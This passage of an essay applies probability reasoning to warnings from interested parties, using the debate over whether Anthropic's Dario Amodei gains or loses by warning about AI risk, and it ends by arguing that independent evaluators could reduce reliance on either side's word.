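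A warning can also go against the interests of the person who gives it. Suppose an executive would lose a fortune if people thought his product was dangerous. There might be only a 50 per cent chance that he would warn you if the danger were real, and a 2 per cent chance if it were not. His warning should raise your estimate of the danger from 10 per cent to about 74 per cent. The disinterested witness's warning would raise it less, even though the executive would keep quiet about half of the real dangers.

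Much of the quarrel over Anthropic is about whether Amodei gains or loses by warning about AI. Sacks thinks he gains by frightening people. Trump's question about why executives would want to cripple their own companies makes Amodei sound more like someone with a fortune to lose. The companies' record on bills suggests that they expect to lose something from strict rules, which makes their warnings more credible than Sacks allows. But nobody knows the right probabilities, and people tend to pick the ones that suit their side. If outside evaluators could examine the models and publish what they found, people would depend much less on the word of either Amodei or Sacks.
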